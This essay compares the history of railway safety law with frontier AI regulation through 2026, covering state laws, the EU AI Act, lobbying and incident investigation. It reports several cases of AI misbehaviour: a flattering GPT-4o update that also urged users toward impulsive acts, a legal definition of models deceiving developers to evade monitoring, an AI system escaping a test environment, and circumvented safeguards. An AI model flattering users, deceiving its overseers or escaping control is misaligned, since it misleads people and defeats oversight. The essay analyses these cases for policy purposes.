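Another possibility is that legislators mostly required equipment that companies were going to buy anyway. American passenger trains had air brakes long before any federal law. Railroads also began fitting better brakes and couplers to freight cars before 1893, partly because the equipment raised productivity, as Aldrich notes.

If this view is right, opposition will fade as more companies install a device, and legislators will avoid requiring expensive ones. British passenger brakes match the first prediction, and British goods wagons match the second. Esbester finds that between 1900 and 1914 the British companies consistently steered officials away from costly equipment. He also cites Usselman's argument that American railroads chose the innovations that seemed least likely to disrupt their work. A company could install better couplers without changing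 how it ran its trains, but the block system and shorter hours required such changes, which helps to explain the managers' resistance that Schwantes found.

This explanation is less convincing about whether the law mattered. Companies installed most freight couplers after the 1893 Act, because a company that installed them before others did gained little. Positive train control is an even clearer exception, because Congress required it even though its cost far exceeded its benefits.

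### Organised workers

If union pressure made the rules binding, laws should protect staff as well as passengers, keep being passed between disasters, and become more common as unions grow stronger. Britain fits this fairly well. Esbester counts no law specifically about railway workers' safety between 1825 and 1893. MPs friendly to the unions promoted the 1893 Act on working hours, but its wording concerned passenger safety. After 1895 union pressure grew, and Parliament gained labour members and lost railway directors. In 1900 it passed the Act on dangers to railway staff. The companies had contributed to this by refusing to recognise unions, which then took their complaints to Parliament.

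After 1914 the unions gave priority to wages and hours, and for decades Parliament passed no new law specifically on railway workers' safety. This fits the explanation too, though war, company mergers and competition from road transport also occupied everyone involved.

According to Aldrich, the success of the coupler law impressed unions in the United States, and after 1900 they campaigned for the many smaller safety laws that followed. McDonald notes that unions are still generally the leading supporters of stronger rules and enforcement.

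Unions could keep up pressure after public anger about an accident had faded, but they often lost when the remedy was expensive. The British union failed to get safer wagon couplings in 1889 and again on the joint committee set up in 1906. In 1912 a union newspaper complained that if the committee's purpose had been to smother the agitation, it had "largely succeeded".

### Why a rich company might prefer a court

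The economists Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the United States turned from lawsuits to regulators between 1887 and 1917 because companies had grown large enough to influence the courts. They count bribery and intimidation as influence, but also hiring better lawyers, causing long delays and having a say in who became a judge. They cite an observation from 1888 that one modest Boston railroad employed three times as many people as the state of Massachusetts.

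A company in their model compares the cost of a precaution with the penalty it expects for going without, and with the cost of using its influence to escape that penalty. Suppose that a safety device costs a railroad $10,000 a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. The accident would do $300,000 of harm, so the device prevents an average of $15,000 of harm a year and is worth buying. Suppose also that the company can escape any penalty, from a judge or a regulator, by spending $60,000 on influence once it is in trouble. These figures are invented, but the comparison follows the model:

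| | Damages in court | Fine from a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty each year without the device | 5% | 50% |
| Size of the penalty | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Average yearly cost of paying it | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Average yearly cost of escaping it through influence | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Cheapest choice for the company | Use influence | Buy the device for $10,000 |

The average penalty is the same in both cases, but the company faces lawsuits rarely and the regulator's fines often. When it is sued, it is worth spending $60,000 on influence to avoid $300,000 in damages. Raising the damages to $1 million would change nothing, because the company would still spend the $60,000. Each fine is too small to be worth fighting, but the fines are frequent enough that the company can't ignore them.

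This result requires regulators to catch breaches more often than accidents happen, but not to be more honest than judges. That detection rate is realistic if an inspector can find breaches by looking at the equipment. Glaeser and Shleifer add that workers and customers can report breaches of a clear rule. They also expect regulators to resist pressure better because their careers depend on finding violations, and because a government agency is a stronger opponent in court than an injured individual.

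Regulation wastes some money because it makes every company buy the device, including those whose accidents it would not prevent. Damages let each company decide whether to buy it, so in the model courts are the better choice when influence is expensive. With the figures above, courts work if influence costs more than $200,000. Between $20,000 and $200,000 only the regulator works, and below $20,000 neither does.

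Company size matters because influencing officials may not cost a larger company more. For a railroad ten times as large, the device would cost $100,000 a year, and a regulator who caught half the breaches would need a fine of more than $200,000. If influence still cost $60,000, the company could escape that fine too. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore see breaking up monopolies, which made companies smaller, as part of the same programme as reforming the civil service, which made officials harder to influence.

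The model's results follow only if a company pays for influence when it faces a penalty, but the paper describes influence as something a company buys in advance. American railroads did buy some in advance, through free passes and lawyers on retainer. If permanent protection cost $60,000 a year, the company above would buy the device under either system. If protection cost $8,000 a year, the company would buy that instead and ignore both systems.

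The railway evidence for corrupted courts is also mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer describe judges taking sides in Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould's fight for the Erie railroad. They also cite an 1866 ruling that a railroad which started a fire owed damages only for the house next to it. But that ruling could reflect the judges' sincere views about how much a company should pay. The fellow-servant rule, a major obstacle to injured workers' claims, goes back to an 1837 case about a butcher's van. When Congress changed the law in 1908, the cost of a worker's death rose about tenfold, though the courts were the same. This suggests that legal doctrine was a bigger obstacle than corruption, at least for workers' claims.

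### Regulators can give way too

One objection is that companies can influence regulators too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation to increase their profits, a process now called capture. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a paper from the Mercatus Center in Virginia, argues that both courts and regulators can be subverted and that neither is always better.

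Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulatory capture happens, but reply that in 1900 Americans worried far more about corrupt judges than about commissioners who hoped for jobs in industry. This is evidence of what reformers feared, but regulators may have behaved differently. Their better argument is that the companies fought most of the new rules, which would be unlikely if the rules had been meant to enrich them.

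British regulators gave way without any sign of bribery. Esbester describes the companies questioning officials' expertise while promising to act voluntarily. In 1905 the Great Western's staff magazine reported that the Board of Trade's demands "were not always wise or practicable". By 1914 the chief inspecting officer was praising the companies' "tremendous efforts" to make their men more careful, a campaign they had started partly to avoid new laws.

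Regulators probably give way more easily when they have more discretion. Under the 1893 Act, an inspector only had to check whether a coupler worked, which left little to bargain over. Officials did have discretion over the Act's deadline and the British rule on brake levers, and in both cases the companies won years of delay.

### Which explanations compete

Kolko's explanation conflicts with the ones based on disasters and unions over who wanted the law. His is weaker for most railway safety rules, though rules on explosives are the main exception. A second dispute is whether companies adopted safety devices because the devices paid for themselves or because the law made them. Passenger air brakes spread across the United States without a federal law, but freight couplers probably needed one. MacDonagh also disagrees with Glaeser and Shleifer about why governments came to rely on inspectors.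 In Britain this was mainly because earlier laws had failed, as MacDonagh's account predicts, and corrupt judges had little to do with it.

The other explanations mostly describe different stages of one process. Engineers first had to make a device that worked, and some companies had to adopt it, which divided the industry and weakened opposition to a law. Officials collected the evidence and often supplied the law's wording. Legislators then voted only under pressure, which came from a disaster in Britain in 1889 and from a long campaign by Coffin and the unions in the United States in 1893. After that, the rule's effect depended on whether inspectors and workers could spot a breach and whether the courts would back them.

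## Frontier AI, 2023–2026: the rules, the lobbying and the public reaction

Two safety laws written for developers of the most capable AI models are in force in December 2026: California's SB 53 and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that apply from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has mostly asked developers for voluntary commitments.

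### From promises to state laws

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first promises in July 2023. They told the White House they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign them a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

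In October 2023 President Joe Biden also issued an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The requirement was binding, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The promise that lasted came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, in which each company explains which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them.

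California's legislature tried to go much further that summer with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. If a breach caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat. For the cheapest model covered, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

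MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned with a plan based on transparency. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must:

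- publish a framework that explains how they handle ten subjects, such as outside testing and the security of unreleased models, and then comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its catastrophic risks;
- send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months; and
- report critical safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law doesn't set how low that risk must be before a company may release a model, so each company chooses its own threshold.

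SB 53 is therefore close to the British Acts of 1873 and 1878, which made railway companies report on their signals and brakes, but it also makes companies keep their published promises. The leading companies had already done much of what the law required, as with passenger brakes in 1889. The legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that some of them reported too little.

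Legislators weakened the bill during its passage, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists further late changes, including one that made risk assessments of internal use confidential.

New York's RAISE Act shrank in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite without that ban and signed it on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

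Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. California has no such requirement. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and it can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the fines. The ICC used a similar power to tighten the 1903 brake law without going back to Congress.

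Illinois went further on checking by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under an Act signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the Act passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. But the framework and audit duties do not start until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

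### The European rules

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, reduce any serious risks and protect it from theft. A code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, describes one way to comply.

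Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, which no American state can do under the laws described here.

Other parts of the AI Act have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due to start six days after the Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

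### Do the duties pass the four tests?

The main duties do unevenly on the four tests of an enforceable rule:

| Duty | Specific? | Can an outsider detect a breach? | Does breaking it cost more? | Is it hard to put off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and model reports (California) | On subjects, but not on how safe a model must be | Yes, by reading the website | Probably, since publishing is cheap | Yes |
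| Follow the framework (California) | Only if the company wrote it precisely | Rarely, unless staff speak up | Often not | No, the company can rewrite it |
| Send summaries of internal risks (California) | Partly | Officials can see if one is missing, but the public cannot | Probably | Mostly, though the company can propose its own schedule |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU) | Partly, with detail in the code | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Yes | Mostly, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
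| File a disclosure statement (New York, from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Probably, since filing is cheap | Yes |

The duty to follow the framework matters most for safety, but it is the weakest of the five because a company can change a framework it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can cite the published changes, and some customers might care. But the 1893 coupler law would have achieved much less if each railroad could have changed the definition of an automatic coupler.

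The Illinois audits should make breaches easier to find from 2028. But they won't make the duty stricter, because auditors will check each company against its own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable for 2026, since nobody has a test for a safe model as clear as the one Parliament had for a good brake in 1889. But the railway record suggests that regulation should not stop at transparency, because compulsory reports did far less for brakes than for signals.

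### Fines and revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of this revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation about 23 minutes.

The European maximum is much higher. A full year at the same rate would produce $68 billion in revenue, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. The limit would lag behind current revenue, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion.

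Revenue is only a rough guide, since a small fine can still deter a company if obeying is cheaper. A $1 million fine is probably enough to make a company publish a document, but much less likely to make it hold back a model. Suppose Anthropic's framework required it to delay a release by a week, and the delay cost it 1 per cent of that week's revenue. It would lose about $13 million by obeying and risk a $1 million fine by releasing the model anyway. The company might still obey to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but the fine would add little incentive.

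The $100 railroad fine looks even smaller, but it applied each time a railroad hauled an unfitted car, so a railroad that hauled 10,000 of them once a day risked $1 million a day. A frontier developer releases only a few models a year, so its fines cannot add up the same way unless courts count each day, or each broken promise, as a separate violation.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

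On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed what the White House calls an accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six signatories.

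The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

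Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the accord sets no penalty if it hasn't. The Board of Trade's 1877 circular on brakes also set no penalty, and its conditions became law only twelve years later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

AI companies may already have one federal duty, which is to get export licences for some models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, writes that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed these licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If this account is right, the government can restrict a model under trade law without a new AI statute. But export controls cover who may receive a model abroad, and would not stop a company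 from releasing an unsafe one at home.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among developers' duties under the bill, which are heavier for larger companies. According to BillTrack50, government-licensed assessors would examine the largest developers continuously, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

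That last power resembles the Board of Trade's power to postpone the opening of a railway line. But the Board only had to find that the works were incomplete, while the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was close.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This requirement would address a real concern by protecting companies from hasty or political orders, but it would also put the burden of proof on officials who know far less about the model than its developer does.

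### Who should override whom

Both bills would override some state laws, which Congress and the White House have tried to do before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers.

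The usual argument for an override is that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Railroads accepted a national accident-reporting law in 1910 partly for this reason. Law firms disagree about how serious the problem is for AI. Levi and colleagues, at Skadden, call the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three frontier laws similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for these three laws, because New York copied many of its definitions word for word from California. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid their laws.

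An override could still be worthwhile if the federal law added what the states lack, such as licensed assessors and a power to stop a model. Without these, its main effect would be to remove existing binding American rules.

None of this is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects that Democratic control of both chambers could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

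### Lobbying and campaign money

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their lobbying spending more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and a little over $3 million in the same years. Meta reported more than $26 million in 2025, but that covers all its businesses.

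The sums committed to electoral politics are larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, in the second half of 2025, according to election filings. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

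Anthropic's gift alone was twenty times the largest fine California can impose for one violation. Avoiding penalties, the motive in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, can't explain why donors would spend $100 million when the fines are $1 million. The donors are presumably more concerned about future laws, and the cuts to the California and New York penalties suggest that legislators could still be persuaded.

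Frontier developers have no equivalent of the railway directors who sat in the House of Commons, and both houses of Congress now bar members from serving as directors of public companies. The industry does have some links to the executive branch. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. That does not show that he favours the industry, but the 1840 Railway Act would have barred a recent railway director from becoming an inspector.

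The developers are also openly divided over safety law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European rules. American railroads split in a similar way in 1893, but a developer with a careful framework benefits less directly when a rival adopts one than a railroad did when its neighbours fitted couplers. The rival's framework still gives the developer some protection from being undercut, and the developer would probably suffer from the public reaction if a rival's model caused a disaster.

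### Public concern and the September resignations

Americans were becoming more worried about AI before anyone resigned. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about its growing use rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, described a surge of public attention. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

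On 16 September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more broadly willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign that followed, according to Smith. If most people think AI is moving too fast but vote on other issues, a legislator who ignores their concern runs little risk.

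The September resignations cannot have caused any of the binding rules so far, because California, New York and Illinois had all passed their laws by July. Public alarm probably helped persuade the companies to sign the White House accord within weeks of the resignations, but the accord contains only promises. The FRONTIER Act was already two months old when the resignations happened. In its launch statement, Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, but this too happened after the bill's June draft.

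Earlier complaints by staff may have had more effect. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The letter doesn't fully explain this protection, because SB 1047 already contained protections for whistleblowers when the letter was published. This protection is also narrower than the signatories wanted, since it doesn't cover contractors or warnings to the press.

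## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

The European Union has required frontier developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate |
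| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". In the California Legislature's text it is any of four events:

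- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage).
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

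The deception clause is the only one that applies before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until it led to a death or an injury. Since 1910, American railroads have had to report collisions that only damaged equipment.

Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, choose not to report an incident and face no fine under either Act.

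New York's deadline is harder to evade than California's. In the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the period began.

The European definition is much wider. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights (quoted in full in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). But the harm must have happened, so near misses don't count.

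The deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act's own clause, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, doesn't specify a number of days. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies following the code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They have to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Unlike American railroads, companies filling in the form don't have to state the cause.

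### How many incidents there have been

Public records do not show how many incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's confidential reporting portal, gives no total, and the European Commission does not appear to have published one. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, and New York must do so starting in January 2028, but both states' summaries will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names.

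Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, and a company may write more frankly if its rivals won't read it. But publicity worked on the railways largely because people could see which company lagged behind the others, and totals that don't name companies can't show that. A state could protect sensitive details and still name the company once it had fixed the problem.

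For now, the public record of AI incidents consists mostly of news stories. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary project modelled on aviation safety records, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems of every kind. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, which drew on 4,743 reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it, but the project has no investigators. The database therefore contains what journalists noticed, and its totals are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail.

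Its editors have asked developers and the organisations using AI to explain what went wrong, but only 48 of the 962 incidents, or 5 per cent, had an official response. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company was known to have both built and run the system. Incidents whose makers were unknown, mostly deepfakes, seem to have produced the strongest demands for new laws. Richards and her colleagues also found tentative signs that victims got more substantial responses if they were organisations rather than individual users.

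A fatal crash in 2018 shows what an investigator can add. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and because this was a road accident, the NTSB investigated and published its findings. Richards and colleagues describe a later study that used the public reports on such a crash to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational. Most incidents in the database have no official report that would allow a study like this.

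### Who could investigate

The table compares the NTSB's powers today with those of the bodies that deal with frontier AI. Its first four rows are based on the 1871 Act on British railway inspectors. The column for the Commission covers its powers over general-purpose models.

| | NTSB | California | European Commission | British and US AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Yes | No | Access to the model and the computers running it, but not to offices | By agreement |
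| Witnesses | Can summon them | No | Cannot summon them | No |
| Papers | Can demand them | Only the reports that SB 53 requires | Can demand them | By agreement |
| Publication | Full reports | Anonymous yearly summary | No duty to publish an incident report | When they choose |
| Separate from the regulator | Yes | Partly: one office receives reports and the attorney general sues | No | Yes, neither is a regulator |
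| Own reports kept out of damages suits | Yes | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to verify them. The attorney general could obtain evidence in a lawsuit, though by then the company would be defending itself.

The European Commission is far better equipped. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it demand a model's source code and weights, and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. It can also appoint outside experts, but must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. This is looser than the 1840 Railway Act's ban on recent railway directors, because such contracts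 don't automatically disqualify an expert. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

The developer also has good reason to cooperate, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the full fine for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The European Commission both investigates and punishes, which gives witnesses the same reason for caution that British railway staff had until 2005. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider reporting an incident an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure companies a little, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using what it learns to impose a fine.

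Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the opposite problem. Both employ people who can test advanced models, and developers can speak to them without facing a fine, but they rely on voluntary agreements. Neither has the legal power to enter a company, summon its staff or demand its records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists Britain's code of practice for frontier AI as still non-statutory in September 2026. The two institutes are therefore closer to the railway inspectors before 1871, who investigated accidents "on sufferance".

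### Proposals for an investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. He described three kinds of independent oversight: reviewing plans in advance, monitoring systems in use and investigating failures. All three are useful, but the Board of Trade's trouble over the Tay Bridge suggests that a body that did not approve an AI model should investigate its failures.

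The United States briefly had something similar for computer security. President Biden's administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it existed only because of an executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. An AI board would probably need a statute, its own budget and members whom a president could not easily remove.

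An AI incident board might not need many staff at first. The 1871 Act let the Board of Trade choose which accidents to investigate, and an AI board could likewise choose a few incidents each year to investigate thoroughly.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI later said it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

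OpenAI thought the main cause was probably a new training reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

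An inspector could test OpenAI's account rather than take the company's word for it. After Armagh, Hutchinson reassembled the train and ran it up the hill again. An AI investigator could put the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions of the model and count how often each one endorsed a bad idea. To check the cause, the company could retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward and see whether the flattery disappeared. Retraining would cost more than Hutchinson's test did, but it would show whether OpenAI's explanation was correct.

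Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need records of how people used the system and of design decisions, safeguards and approvals. Users have their own conversations, but OpenAI holds nearly everything else, including both versions of the model, the training records, the trial results and the testers' comments. The inspector would also want to question the testers and whoever overruled them.

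That decision deserves the most attention. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people inside an organisation have usually known about the hazard before a disaster, as some engineers did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, but the organisation fails to act because of deadlines, money or poor communication. An inquiry that stopped at the thumbs-up reward would be incomplete in the same way as one that blamed Armagh entirely on a badly applied hand brake.

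An inspector could reasonably recommend that OpenAI test every update for flattery against a fixed standard and that, when expert testers object, a named manager answer them in writing before the release. OpenAI did promise something similar when it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. But as at Walton Junction, an outsider could not make the company keep its promise.

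If the same thing happened with a new model today, California could not order either change. The developer probably would not have to report the incident there, because the update caused no known death or catastrophe. In Europe, the developer would have to report it only if it found a link to serious harm. The European Commission could order changes if it decided that the flattery posed a systemic risk, but lawyers could dispute that for a long time. The US Federal Trade Commission could demand documents under consumer-protection law, but mainly to decide whether the company had broken that law. The British and American AI institutes could only offer advice.

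### Harms without a collision

The GPT-4o case also shows where the comparison with railways is weakest. Hutchinson could count 78 dead at Armagh, but nobody knows how many people the flattering update hurt, or whether it seriously hurt anyone. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something disastrous, such as stopping a necessary medicine, about 500 people would have done so, more than six times the number who died at Armagh. But they would be scattered across the world, and most would have had other reasons for what they did, so each case would look like a private misfortune.

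When one model harms many people slightly, or fails in the same way in thousands of places, it isn't clear whether that is one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Companies' own monitoring won't always detect incidents either. In one study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents. That study covered technical failures, which are easier to notice than bad advice.

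Coffin and the ICC dealt with a similar problem, the scattered injuries of railroad workers, by counting them. Health officials look for harms from medicines in a similar way, by comparing people who take a drug with people who don't. If the developer shared the data, researchers could compare users who had received an AI update with users who hadn't yet. Such a comparison works best for common harms that appear quickly.

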